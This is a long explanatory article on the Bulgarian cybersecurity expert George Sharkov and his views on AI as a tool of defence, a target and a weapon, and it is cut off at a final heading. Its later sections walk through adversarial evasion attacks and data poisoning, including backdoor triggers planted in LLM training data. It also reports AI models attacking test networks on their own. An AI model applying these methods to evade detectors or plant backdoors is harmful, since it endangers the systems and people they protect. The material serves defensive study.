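# George Sharkov on the security of AI systems and AI in cyber defence

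## George Sharkov's work and the record of his views

George Sharkov is a Bulgarian computer scientist who directs a software-engineering centre in Sofia and heads a cybersecurity laboratory there. From 2014 to 2017 he was Bulgaria's national cybersecurity coordinator, and since 2018 he has sat on European groups that advise on artificial intelligence (AI) or write standards for it. Since 2019, mostly in talks to officials and engineers, he has discussed how security teams use AI to find attacks that people would miss, how attackers can fool or corrupt AI systems, and how attackers use AI themselves.

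### From expert systems to cyber defence

Sharkov came to AI through biology. According to a biography from WSA (the World Summit Awards, a prize for digital projects), he received his degree from Sofia University in 1986 and did a doctorate in AI with research in biophysics and genetics. Much of AI at the time consisted of expert systems, programs that reach conclusions by chaining together explicit rules written from a specialist's knowledge. Sharkov worked on expert systems for planning biophysical experiments and for reading microscope images. One of them, ISIA, which he and Boiko Balev presented in 1990, modelled the objects under the microscope and the physical and chemical processes they undergo, and used experts' rules of thumb to recognise and measure the objects.

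Sharkov then did postdoctoral work in Ghent on infrared images of tobacco leaves. In *Анотации на публикации* (an annotated list of publications), he credits AI-based methods with matching leaf temperature to the plant's chemistry and calls the resulting line of research revolutionary. He wrote the list to support his candidacy for an academic post, so he had an incentive to overstate the work's importance.

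Few medical expert systems of that generation were used outside the laboratory. Sharkov (2021), in *Harnessing the Potential of AI Against Covid-19 through the Lens of Cybersecurity*, attributes this to missing common-sense knowledge and too little computing power. His later work focuses on AI that learns from data, which has different security problems because its rules were not written by people, who therefore cannot simply read through them for mistakes.

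From 1994 Sharkov managed software teams for banks and online markets. According to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's short biography, *George Sharkov*, he has directed the European Software Institute – Center Eastern Europe (ESI CEE) since 2003. (The World Summit Awards biography dates the founding of what it calls ESI Center Bulgaria to 2004.) The centre began as a partnership between a Spanish software institute, the Bulgarian software industry and a state agency, and opened its own cyber-resilience team in 2013. Sharkov has also headed the Cybersecurity Lab at Sofia Tech Park, a state-backed research park, since 2016. Sofia Tech Park's *Cybersecurity Laboratory* lists research on AI methods for cyber defence and on protecting AI systems, as well as services including courses, audits and consulting. Sharkov therefore has a professional interest in organisations taking these risks seriously,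 though that is not evidence against the risks.

As national coordinator, he led the work on Bulgaria's cybersecurity strategy, "Cyber Resilient Bulgaria 2020", adopted in 2016. He advised the prime minister in 2017 and then the defence minister. His 2020 slides list the defence post, but the title slide of an October 2023 talk does not, which is weak evidence of when the post ended. The 2023 slide lists him as an associate professor at the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences and head of the centre and the lab.

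His European roles began in 2018, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, recruited outside experts to advise on its AI strategy. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association for small technology firms, reported in *DIGITAL SME expert George Sharkov joins European Commission Expert Group* that the Commission had chosen Sharkov, the association's expert, from nearly 500 applicants for a group of 52. The European Commission (2018) set the first meeting for 27 June. According to the Commission, the group wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and its mandate ended in July 2020. These dates are official, but the evidence for Sharkov's membership comes from the association and his slides.

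The organisations themselves name him in the other two roles. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, planned a working group on AI security in March 2020. *Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (ENISA, 2020) gives its term as up to one year. The group's 15 members were to advise the agency and help it map the threats to AI systems. ENISA published the map that December as *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), which lists Sharkov as a member of the group under both the Bulgarian defence ministry and ESI CEE.

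ETSI, one of three European standards bodies recognised by the EU, had meanwhile opened an industry group on securing AI in October 2019. After the group had done four years of preparatory work, ETSI (2023) announced that it would become a full technical committee, TC SAI, in December 2023. Cadzow (2024) listed three vice-chair posts for election in February 2024 in *Current and Future Activities of ETSI TC SAI (Securing Artificial Intelligence)*. The committee's flyer, *Securing Artificial Intelligence* (ETSI, 2026), lists Sharkov as one of three vice-chairs, his most recent European role.

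### Models, training data and security monitoring

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by a person. To build a detector for malware (software designed to do harm), for example, developers collect many files and label each one harmful or harmless. They convert each file into a row of numbers describing features such as which system functions it calls or how random its contents look. The model multiplies those numbers by weights and combines the results into a score, where a high score means "probably harmful". The weights are arbitrary at first, so the scores are useless. During training, each score is compared with the file's label and the weights are adjusted slightly to reduce the error, many times over the whole collection. The trained model can then score files that nobody has labelled.

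Such a detector learns everything it can do from that collection, which is called the training data. The model learns any mistakes in the labels, and it may miss types of attack that have no examples in the data.

A malware detector is usually one of many security tools. A company's computers record events such as logins, file transfers and alarms from individual programs. Security information and event management (SIEM) software gathers these records in one place and correlates them. A single failed login means little, but two hundred failed logins, followed by a successful one from abroad and then a large transfer at three in the morning, suggest a break-in. The people who watch the SIEM's output and respond to it form the security operations centre (SOC).

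Even an accurate detector can give a SOC far more false alarms than real ones, because most events on a network are harmless. Suppose a network produces a million events a day and a hundred of them belong to attacks. A detector that catches all hundred but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Cutting that rate to 0.1% would still leave ten false alarms for every real one. Filtering out false alarms is one use of machine learning in SIEMs that Sharkov names in the Covid-19 paper, along with watching for unusual behaviour and responding quickly. He gives no figures for how well it works.

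### AI as defence, as target and as weapon

The same malware detector can serve to explain the division into which most of Sharkov's material falls.

**AI for cybersecurity** means using AI to detect, analyse or respond to attacks on any computer system, whether or not that system contains AI. A company does this when it runs the detector to protect its network.

But an attacker can evade the detector by padding a harmful file with harmless-looking content until its score drops below the alarm threshold. Worse, an attacker who can add mislabelled files to the training data can train the model to classify a whole family of malware as safe. Protecting AI systems, their data and their models from attack is called **cybersecurity for AI**. Securing the server that runs the detector is necessary but not sufficient, because the padded file arrives as an ordinary input.

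An attacker may use a program that generates hundreds of variants of the malware, tests them and keeps those that get through. This is **misuse of AI**, which means using AI to create attacks or strengthen existing ones.

The categories overlap. If the attacker's program generates variants to fool the company's detector, that is both a misuse of AI and a failure of cybersecurity for AI. ENISA's categories overlap in the same way. Its "malicious use" category includes both attacks that use AI to improve on traditional methods and attacks aimed at subverting someone else's AI, although preventing the second kind is the purpose of "cybersecurity for AI". The overlap does little harm if the categories are used to sort problems rather than incidents. The two problems can also occur separately. Someone who pads the file by hand attacks an AI system without using AI, and a criminal who uses AI to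 write a convincing email to an accountant misuses AI without attacking anyone else's.

Sharkov may have helped to devise this scheme as a member of ENISA's working group, or he may have adopted it from ENISA. His 2020 slides for the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, are titled *Cyber for AI &lt;&gt; AI for Cyber* and name only two parts, protection of AI and protection by AI. The three-part version appears in ENISA's threat map of December 2020. It appears again in 2021, first in issue 5 of a cybersecurity newsletter that Sharkov edited with Christina Todorova, published on the site of IICT (2021), the Academy of Sciences' institute for information technology, and then in the Covid-19 paper that December. The paper clearly borrows from ENISA. It quotes ENISA's list of threats to AI, and its four steps for securing AI match ENISA's almost word for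 word, without quotation marks.

The division is now widely shared. ETSI's committee web page, *TC SAI*, lists the same three areas of work, which cover AI as something to defend, as the "problem" and as part of the "solution". It also lists a fourth, on safety and society.

In October 2023 Sharkov used a different formula. One slide in *Weaponizing AI* (2023), from a conference in Sofia, contains only the words "AI – Enabler, Defender, Offender and Target". Three of these roles fit the older scheme directly: the defender is AI for cybersecurity, the target is what cybersecurity for AI protects, and the offender is misuse. "Enabler" fits less clearly. It could mean that AI enables attackers, which would make it nearly a synonym of "offender". More probably it means AI as a useful technology in general, since the previous slide shows robot-assisted surgery, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis.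 The Covid-19 paper has a similar fourth topic, the use of AI against the pandemic, alongside the three about security. On that reading, the 2023 formula adds a reminder of why people want AI but does not change the analysis of the security problems.

### Slides, papers and event reports

There is less record of Sharkov's views on AI than his list of posts would suggest. It consists mainly of slides from 2019, 2020 and 2023, two papers from 2021 and some short reports of events. Of the 20 entries on ESI CEE's publication page, 13 concern cybersecurity and resilience and only four concern AI. The AI entries are the Covid-19 paper, a 2021 paper with Todorova and Pavel Varbanov on certifying trustworthy AI, a 2022 paper on the skills AI engineers need, and a 2023 paper on regulation and competitiveness, which has 16 authors.

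The papers are the best evidence of Sharkov's views because he states them there in full sentences under his own name. However, the papers are surveys rather than experiments, and their sources are not always separate. The Covid-19 paper acknowledges the newsletter as its starting point and shares long passages with it, so a claim that appears in both counts as one claim by Sharkov, not two.

Slides are harder to use. They are good evidence that a speaker raised a topic by a certain date, and in what context, but not always of what he said about it. The 2020 slides, for example, show that Sharkov was asking whether human oversight of AI is always possible, but without a transcript one cannot tell what answer he gave, or how firmly. Some lines on the slides also cannot safely be taken as his opinion. His 2020 and 2023 slides both reproduce the same passages from MITRE, an American non-profit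 research organisation, on how it is not too late to build security into AI. Their reuse after three years suggests that he agrees with them, though he did not write them.

The 2023 deck needs particular care because Sharkov evidently assembled it from several talks. Some slides are dated 1 August and others 31 October, and a few have the footer of a presentation with another title, "Security & Trust for Artificial Intelligence". Articles, reports and other people's diagrams fill much of the deck, and only some have a link to the original. The strongest evidence of Sharkov's own thinking is the material he composed for the deck or kept returning to, such as the four-role formula or the pairing of "AI for cyber" with "cyber for AI".

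Event reports give Sharkov's views as someone else heard them, and sometimes in translation. Sofia Tech Park (2021) summarised in English an interview that he gave to Bloomberg TV in Bulgaria that March. In the headline, he says that there will be no digitalisation without data security. In the first line of the text, the same remark also includes the implementation of AI. The summary later has him describing an EU white paper "for cybersecurity", which his own paper of that year correctly calls a white paper on AI. Such reports can confirm that he held a view in outline, but they are not reliable evidence of his exact words.

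Sources from after 2023 show which posts Sharkov held but give hardly any of his opinions. ETSI's 2026 flyer gives his name and title but no statement from him, and the newest AI paper on his centre's list is the one with 16 authors. No talk, recording or interview from 2024 to 2026, in English or Bulgarian, has come to light in which he sets out his views on AI and security. His latest known dated statement of them is therefore the Sofia deck of 31 October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT.

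## From 2019: the case for AI in cyber defence

On 3 and 4 June 2019 ENISA held a conference in Athens on how AI could help the EU manage a large cyber crisis. Sharkov, who attended for the Bulgarian defence ministry, argued that crisis managers needed AI because the networks modern society runs on had become too complex for people to follow unaided. He had been making the point about complexity for several years. His argument that machine learning should be the solution was newer, and he has given much less support for it.

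### Why complexity might call for AI

Sharkov first claims that digital society as a whole is now a system of systems, a network of independently run systems whose joint behaviour cannot be predicted from the parts. An electricity grid is one example. Its power stations, distributors and traders each have their own computers, managers and aims, but homes get power only if they all work together.

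The second is that its behaviour is emergent, meaning that the whole does things that none of its parts does alone. Sharkov (2017) points out in *A System-of-Systems Approach to Cyber Security and Resilience* that this can help or harm. The whole may be more reliable than its parts, because one part can stand in for another, or less reliable, because the parts exchange information badly. The parts also keep changing, so the whole passes through states that nobody designed or tested.

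Adding up the risks of each system therefore misses the risks that lie between them. Sharkov describes two such risks. In a cascade, one service fails and takes down the services that depend on it. In what he calls the synergy effect, incidents that look unrelated cause damage by accumulating over time. His best example is an industrial plant where malware has corrupted the sensors. They send false data through channels that work perfectly, and the control room acts on the readings because its own computers are clean. A security team that watches only one part of the plant may see nothing wrong, so Sharkov wants both sender and receiver to check the data they exchange, using machine learning to pick out values that do not fit.

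In Athens he applied this to crises. Officials in a crisis need a current picture of what is failing and what depends on it. He concluded that if people cannot track emergent behaviour unaided, they need machine learning to build that picture.

That last step is the weakest. People who cannot keep track unaided need tools, but not necessarily tools that learn. A fixed rule can reject a pressure reading that the pump could never produce, and an operator can cut unnecessary connections or keep a manual backup. Sharkov's own paper says that the dependencies behind cascades are relatively easy to identify and trace. For unknown flaws, it recommends resilience, the ability to keep working through an attack.

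Emergence is also a problem for machine learning. An anomaly detection model learns from past data what normal activity looks like. In a network that keeps changing, harmless new activity can look as unusual as an attack, so false alarms are likely to be worst where behaviour is hardest to predict. Sharkov's paper does not discuss this problem or report any experiment comparing a learned monitor with a simpler one.

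Some of these doubts came up in Athens. According to Chatzichristos, di Franco and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ENISA's report on the conference, Sharkov's panel questioned tools sold as detecting "zero-day" attacks, which exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. Testing such a tool would require a zero-day attack. The panel wanted benchmarks for AI security tools and advised organisations to try the tools in a controlled setting first. The report attributes these views to the panel, so it is not clear which were Sharkov's.

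In *From Cybersecurity to Collaborative Resiliency*, Sharkov (2016) presents resilience as preparation for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody has thought to look for. In the abstract, he proposes cooperation between government, law and business but does not mention AI. The later Athens report presents AI as a possible way to find "unknown unknown things".

The 2017 paper discusses AI, but it may not fill the gap between the two because its date is misleading. It cites a conference paper from 2018, and its note on the author lists the EU expert group on AI, which first met in June 2018. Sharkov must have finished the text after that, so its passages on AI may be no older than the Athens talk.

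### Machines that watch machines

The paper also sketches how AI would fit into the defence of such a network. Sharkov would link many SOCs into a network of their own, instead of the usual arrangement in which one central SOC watches the systems that many organisations run. The SOCs would share warnings and could also act, for example by changing settings on the systems they watch or switching to a backup site.

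In his 2020 slides, Sharkov drew this in layers. The first contains the ordinary systems and their automated connections. The second links the safety control systems, which in a plant shut equipment down before it does damage. The third links SIEMs and SOCs that use machine learning. Together, the layers maintain a "live" picture of the whole network. The 2017 paper has a similar ring of AI monitoring systems that exchange conclusions.

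But a network of SOCs is also a system of systems, and Sharkov accepts that it would have emergent capabilities of its own. He adds that the AI ring would have some power to make decisions and needs further study. The defence would therefore share the property that made the original network hard to supervise. Suppose one SOC automatically blocks a suspicious data stream, and a second SOC, whose systems rely on that stream, treats its disappearance as an attack and blocks something else. The defenders have then started a cascade without an attacker. On the 2020 slide, Sharkov describes smarter systems as more loosely coupled. That might be a safeguard, since loose coupling slows cascades, but he gives no reason there to expect that smarter systems will be coupled that way.

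Sharkov's uses for AI in defence include malware detection, fewer false alarms and AI that monitors other AI. The first two are well established, though his own evidence for them is mixed. In the Covid-19 paper, he calls AI "inevitable" for cyber defence because attacks are growing in number and complexity, and cites 445 million reported attacks in 2020, twice as many as in 2019. Most social engineering is phishing, but the AI tools he names for it detect deepfakes and fake product reviews. For ransomware, he gives the costs but no AI method. His list of further reading is more helpful, with studies of models that filter phishing emails or flag malicious links that are not yet on any blacklist. Those are narrow tasks with plenty of labelled examples, so success at them is weak evidence that a model could follow a crisis across a whole country's networks, which has few precedents to learn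 from.

Using AI to monitor AI can do more than move the problem if the two systems make different mistakes. If a detector misses 5 attacks in 100 and a second model catches 90% of those, only 0.5 in 100 get past both. But if both models learned from the same files and the same trick works on both, the figure could stay at 5. For this reason, it helps to combine different algorithms, as the Athens panel advised organisations to do.

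It also helps to give the monitor an easier job, such as noticing that a detector's scores have dropped sharply since yesterday, rather than judging every file again. Someone must still check the monitor, so adding AI supervisors only helps human oversight if the last of them is simple enough for a person to check. Adding monitors does not answer the question Sharkov raised in his 2020 slides of whether human oversight is always possible.

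### The Cyber Shockwave exercise

Sharkov's main practical evidence is Cyber Shockwave, a Bulgarian-British exercise held in March 2019, three months before the Athens talk. The British embassy and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) were among its supporters. The defenders were a gas and oil distributor, three ministries and three government agencies. The attackers had four ways in, including one hidden in the supply chain, and spread misinformation through defaced websites, fake news and emails. Sharkov calls this kind of mixed crisis "cybrid". The exercise combined technical attacks with a tabletop part, in which decision-makers talk through what they would do.

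The fullest slide on the exercise is in the 2020 deck. According to that slide, the attacking team used "simple AI/ML" and the exercise demonstrated an asymmetry between the sides. The result after four hours was "3.5 for ??? out of 4". Sharkov may have left the question marks for his audience to fill in. Since there were four attack routes, the result probably means that the attackers succeeded on three and a half of them.

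Even on that reading, we cannot tell from the score what AI contributed, because there was no run in which the attackers worked without it. The hidden supply-chain route alone could have decided the result. So could weaknesses in the defence, because according to the slide, standard operating procedures were missing or not implemented. A fair comparison would put several similar teams of defenders through the same scenario, half against attackers with AI and half against attackers without it. It would also need a description of what the AI did, which is not on the slide.

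The exercise is better evidence for the system-of-systems diagnosis, with two lessons that don't depend on AI. It treated cooperation between the company and the state as a problem in its own right, and the attack came in through a supplier, which fits the slide's line "Small (business) is BIG (threat)".

### AI as a weapon

Sharkov's other argument for AI in defence is that attackers will use it too. In 2019 he showed a slide listing who might use AI maliciously, from militaries, governments and corporations to hackers, criminals, psychopaths and doomsday cults. The slide credits the list to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. The list appears again, without visible credit, in the Sofia deck, *The European cybersecurity landscape and threats* (Sharkov, 2023).

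The 2023 list of motives is not evidence that any of these people have used AI. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. A comment beside the list is easier to test: now that anyone can rent AI as a service, "anyone could be a malicious actor".

The same deck claims that "bad guys" are faster and better at adopting AI. The slide gives no adoption figures for either side, but lists three examples of malware under the words "AI/ML engaged": Stuxnet (2010), BlackEnergy (2015) and Industroyer (2016). In the usual accounts, none of these attacks used machine learning. Stuxnet searched for a specific configuration of industrial controllers in Iran, then ran commands its makers had written in advance. These changed the speed of uranium centrifuges while Stuxnet replayed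 normal readings to the operators. BlackEnergy gave intruders access to the networks of Ukrainian power companies, and the intruders then opened circuit breakers by remote control. Industroyer automated the opening of breakers with modules that used the grid's own communication protocols.

Sharkov may have meant the label for a coming generation of malware, with these three as precursors. Even so, the three are not evidence that attackers had adopted AI. In November 2026, the headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) still placed AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure in the future, "within two years".

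Sharkov ended the Sofia deck by asking how AI differs from the atomic bomb, and answered that AI is a weapon that can create more dangerous weapons. He is partly right, because a program that finds software flaws can supply the material for new attacks. But the comparison leaves out two differences that matter for defence. A bomb needs scarce material that governments can guard, while anyone with a copy of an AI model can make another. The program that finds a flaw can also help to fix it, which a bomb cannot do for the damage it causes. Sharkov's description of AI elsewhere in the deck, as both "Defender" and "Offender", is more accurate than his closing line.

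The only later record of his view is a remark he made while moderating a panel on cybrid warfare in Sofia on 22 May 2024. According to ESI CEE's *“Back to the Cyber Future” Conference a Success*, he suggested that AI should stand for "Another Intelligence" rather than "Artificial Intelligence". He may have meant that AI reasons in ways unlike ours, which would fit his doubts about oversight, but the centre's account does not explain it.

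### Attack and defence in 2026

By 2026 there was much better evidence on what AI can do for an attacker. Earlier in the year the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, was the first to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then built a harder network, called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the designers worked through the likely threats, had the security design reviewed and planted no deliberate way in. A model therefore had to find its own way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. Unlike Cyber Shockwave, the test included an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a control. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra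 succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The test conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test therefore shows that AI can attack a well-built network on its own, but not that it would beat alert defenders, whether or not they used AI.

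It does suggest a better argument for AI in defence than the one Sharkov made in Athens. Thesis9 reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. In 2019 the Athens panel put the average time to notice a sophisticated intruder at 150 days. The figures measure different things, but if an attack can finish overnight, a response that waits for people to read reports in the morning may come too late. This argument depends on speed, so it applies even to a small, simple network with no emergent behaviour.

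Outside the laboratory, the effect on attacks took longer to appear. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This bears out Sharkov's 2023 comment about AI as a service. However, the agency said that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new. Many victims could have protected themselves with ordinary measures, such as installing updates, without AI of their own.

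Defenders have gained too. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in a speech launching its annual report that AI was helping people to find and fix flaws faster than ever. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. This is good evidence that defenders are using AI heavily, but not that they are keeping up, because a count of patches does not show how many known flaws are still open or how many users have installed the fixes.

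Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, Martin reports. The Athens panel noted the same imbalance in 2019, saying that attackers can try anything while defenders must obey regulations and test and justify a new tool before using it. The panel hoped AI would narrow the gap by helping defenders process data faster, but Chismon expects automated defences to struggle to keep pace. His view supports Sharkov's claim that attackers adopt AI faster, at least for 2026, though it does not show that the claim was true in 2023.

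If testing and permission hold defenders back, better models alone will not close the gap. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes one attempt to address these constraints. A government centre run jointly by the NCSC and the science ministry is trying out the most advanced models in the defence of public bodies, to learn how defenders can use them safely.

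## From 2020: AI systems as targets of attack

A company that defends its network with AI must also protect the AI. In the Covid-19 paper, Sharkov accepts that AI systems must meet ordinary cybersecurity requirements because they are software. "But this is not enough", he adds, because their architectures, algorithms and data differ from those of traditional systems.

He does not explain there why the differences matter. Mikel Rodriguez, who oversaw decision-science research at MITRE, gives a reason in MITRE's *Creating an AI Red Team to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, an article that Sharkov's slides date to September 2019. Rodriguez says that ordinary cyberattacks insert changes into code, while attacks on machine learning trick the model's logic in ways that even its author may not understand. Engineers who find a flaw in ordinary code can patch the faulty line, but a model that misreads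 a picture may have no faulty line to patch.

In the paper's abstract, Sharkov goes further and calls for "an entirely new approach to security". That is too strong, because although AI needs security beyond the conventional kind, much of what it needs extends familiar practice. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a talk for the American standards institute NIST, Vassilev (2025) separates flaws in the platform that runs a model from deliberate attacks on the model, but he recommends handling software, data, models, networks and storage together.

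The paper's four steps for securing AI are compatible with this milder view. Defenders should work out which assets need protection and from whom, understand how the organisation governs its data, manage threats jointly with everyone else involved by using shared models and vocabulary, and develop controls specific to AI. The fourth step mostly restates the goal. Sharkov took the steps almost unchanged from ENISA's threat map of December 2020, adding the description of them as "steps" tailored to machine learning. Unfortunately, he cut the most concrete part, ENISA's explanation that data governance includes designing, evaluating and protecting both the data and the training process.

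Sharkov quotes a list of threats from ENISA that includes fragile models, attempts to manipulate models or infer things about them, attacks on machinery that AI controls, manipulated data, data poisoning, misuse of the computing infrastructure, and changes in the environment that alter the data. The list also includes "credible and reliable training datasets" and several kinds of validation, which are remedies rather than threats. ENISA had put the whole list under the heading "Cybersecurity for AI", which can cover both dangers and remedies, but Sharkov relabelled it as threats.

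### How a small change fools a model

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Let x be the input, for example a photograph stored as a row of pixel values. The attacker looks for a change d, with size below a small limit, that makes the model's output for x + d wrong. Biggio (2022), in *Evasion Attacks*, traces this formulation to a 2013 paper he co-wrote. In that version, the attacker knows the model completely and can calculate whether to raise or lower each value.

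A simple model shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose it takes 100,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results to get a score s. It then converts the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). If s is 5.8, the model assigns a 99.7% probability to the image being a stop sign. Now the attacker changes every pixel by 0.0105, about 1% of the range, darkening those with positive weights and brightening the others. Each change moves the score by about 0.0001, but all of them lower it, so the score drops by 10.5 to −4.7 and the probability falls to 0.9%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.03.

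Those two percentages come from a slide in Sharkov's 2023 Sofia deck. People are 100% sure that the first picture shows a stop sign, and the machine's confidence is 99.7%. For the second picture, people are still 100% sure, but the machine's confidence is 0.9%. Real image models are more complex than simple sums, but many small, coordinated changes can add up in them too.

The slide doesn't give a source, name the model or state the size of the change. It also omits how the system classified the sign, and a car that detects a speed limit with high confidence may behave quite differently from one that reaches no clear classification. A single picture can show that evasion is possible but not how often it works. The next slide is more useful for that because it cites two real experiments.

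### Stickers on signs, patches on people

In the first, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) attacked road signs. A pattern on a real sign has to work from many angles and distances, so they optimised it over photographs taken under varied conditions. They also penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce, and confined the changes to areas shaped like graffiti. The stickers were plainly visible. The attack relied on passers-by taking them for vandalism, so the "small limit" here applied more to the change's location than to its strength.

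The team built two sign classifiers and had full access to both. In the stationary tests they photographed signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. In the drive-by tests they filmed from a car at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. Black and white stickers made the first classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every stationary image and in 84.8% of the drive-by frames. The figures were 80% and 87.5% against the second classifier. The first classifier correctly read an unaltered stop sign, filmed as a control, in every frame.

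But the team had cropped each sign out of its picture by hand, which a car cannot rely on. With partly random cropping, the attack's success rate in producing the chosen wrong label fell to 70% and 60%. The team also did not test whether the attack worked without access to the model.

The second experiment hid people from a detector, a model that locates and names objects in a picture. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, attacked YOLOv2, a widely used detector. Without changing the detector, they repeatedly adjusted the pixels of a patch, about 40 cm square when printed, to lower the detector's estimate of the likelihood that any object was there. On test images, the detector found only 26.46% of the people it had found without the patch. With a patch of random noise, it still found 87.14%, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect.

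Thys and colleagues calculated those figures by adding the patch to images digitally. They also filmed people holding a printed patch and found that it worked quite well, but they gave no success rate for it. The patch had to be in the right position and did not transfer well to a detector with a very different design.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested products on sale, which neither experiment above did. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, they tried published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Some attacks did work every time on a particular car, so the danger was real, but it did not generalise.

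One likely reason is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore fool the camera every time it could detect the sign. If an attack works 90% of the time and the camera has ten independent chances, the sign stays hidden only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a nonexistent sign, since one success is enough.

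### Defences in 2025 and 2026

The heading of Sharkov's slide on the two experiments mentions "countermeasures", but the slide's text lists only attacks. The main defence for image classifiers is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it the right answers for the altered images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for many classifiers trained this way. One labels 79% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 53% when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. Another's accuracy drops from 75% to 39%.

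Hardening also makes models less accurate when nobody is attacking. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the most robust models are between 4.6 and 15.1 percentage points less accurate than a typical unhardened one. A company that expects few attacks might reasonably decide against hardening.

A common defence against patches is to find the suspicious area and blank it out before the detector processes the image. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) states that researchers had tested earlier defences of this general kind only on patches. Clothing covered in an attack pattern has no single area to remove, and *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one such set defeated several defences. Researchers have also made progress on attacks that transfer from one detector to another,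 a problem Thys and colleagues left open. The patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) lowered the accuracy of seven detectors, including designs other than the one used to make them.

Evasion is still unsolved at the level of the model. Vassilev points to mathematical results that rule out general guarantees of security for AI algorithms. The car tests suggest that some of the best protection may come from the system around the model, though the protection in those tests looks more like luck than planning.

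### Data poisoning

Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. Suppose a malware detector learns from 10,000 files, and an attacker slips in 20 harmful ones labelled harmless, each containing the same string of characters, which appears in no other file. The detector may learn to let through anything that contains the string. Ordinary tests would miss this backdoor because none of the test files has the string.

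Adding clean data may not help much. With a million clean files instead of 10,000, the poisoned share falls from about 0.2% to 0.002%, but all 20 files containing the string are still labelled harmless. A common feature is harder to poison. If 950 of the 1,000 clean files with that feature are harmful, adding 20 files falsely labelled harmless only reduces the share labelled harmful from 95% to 93%.

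Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found a similar pattern in large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge collections of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

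A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the largest models, the poison was 0.00016% of the training text. When the team further trained existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, even with 100 times more clean data.

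This makes poisoning look more practical than it did when Sharkov's paper came out, since anyone can put 250 pages on the web, though getting a developer to collect them is harder. Anthropic argues that getting pages into the training data, rather than producing enough of them, was already the attacker's main obstacle, and that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the data after the attacker has committed to it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Gibberish is also a mild harm, and the largest commercial models have well over 13 billion parameters.

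In the Covid-19 paper, Sharkov mentions poisoning only in ENISA's list, but he describes another attack on data that is easy to confuse with it. Malware gets into a hospital's image store and uses AI to add fake tumours to scans or remove real ones. The altered scans fooled both people and an AI system. This was not poisoning, because nobody had touched the system's training data. It would become poisoning only if someone trained a model on the altered scans. It also differs from the stop-sign case, where people still recognise the sign, because here the image itself is false and even a sound model would read it wrongly. Sharkov rightly puts the attack under misuse of AI. Ordinary security could stop much of it, for instance by having each scanner sign its images so that later changes can be detected.

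### Is the quality of AI a sum?

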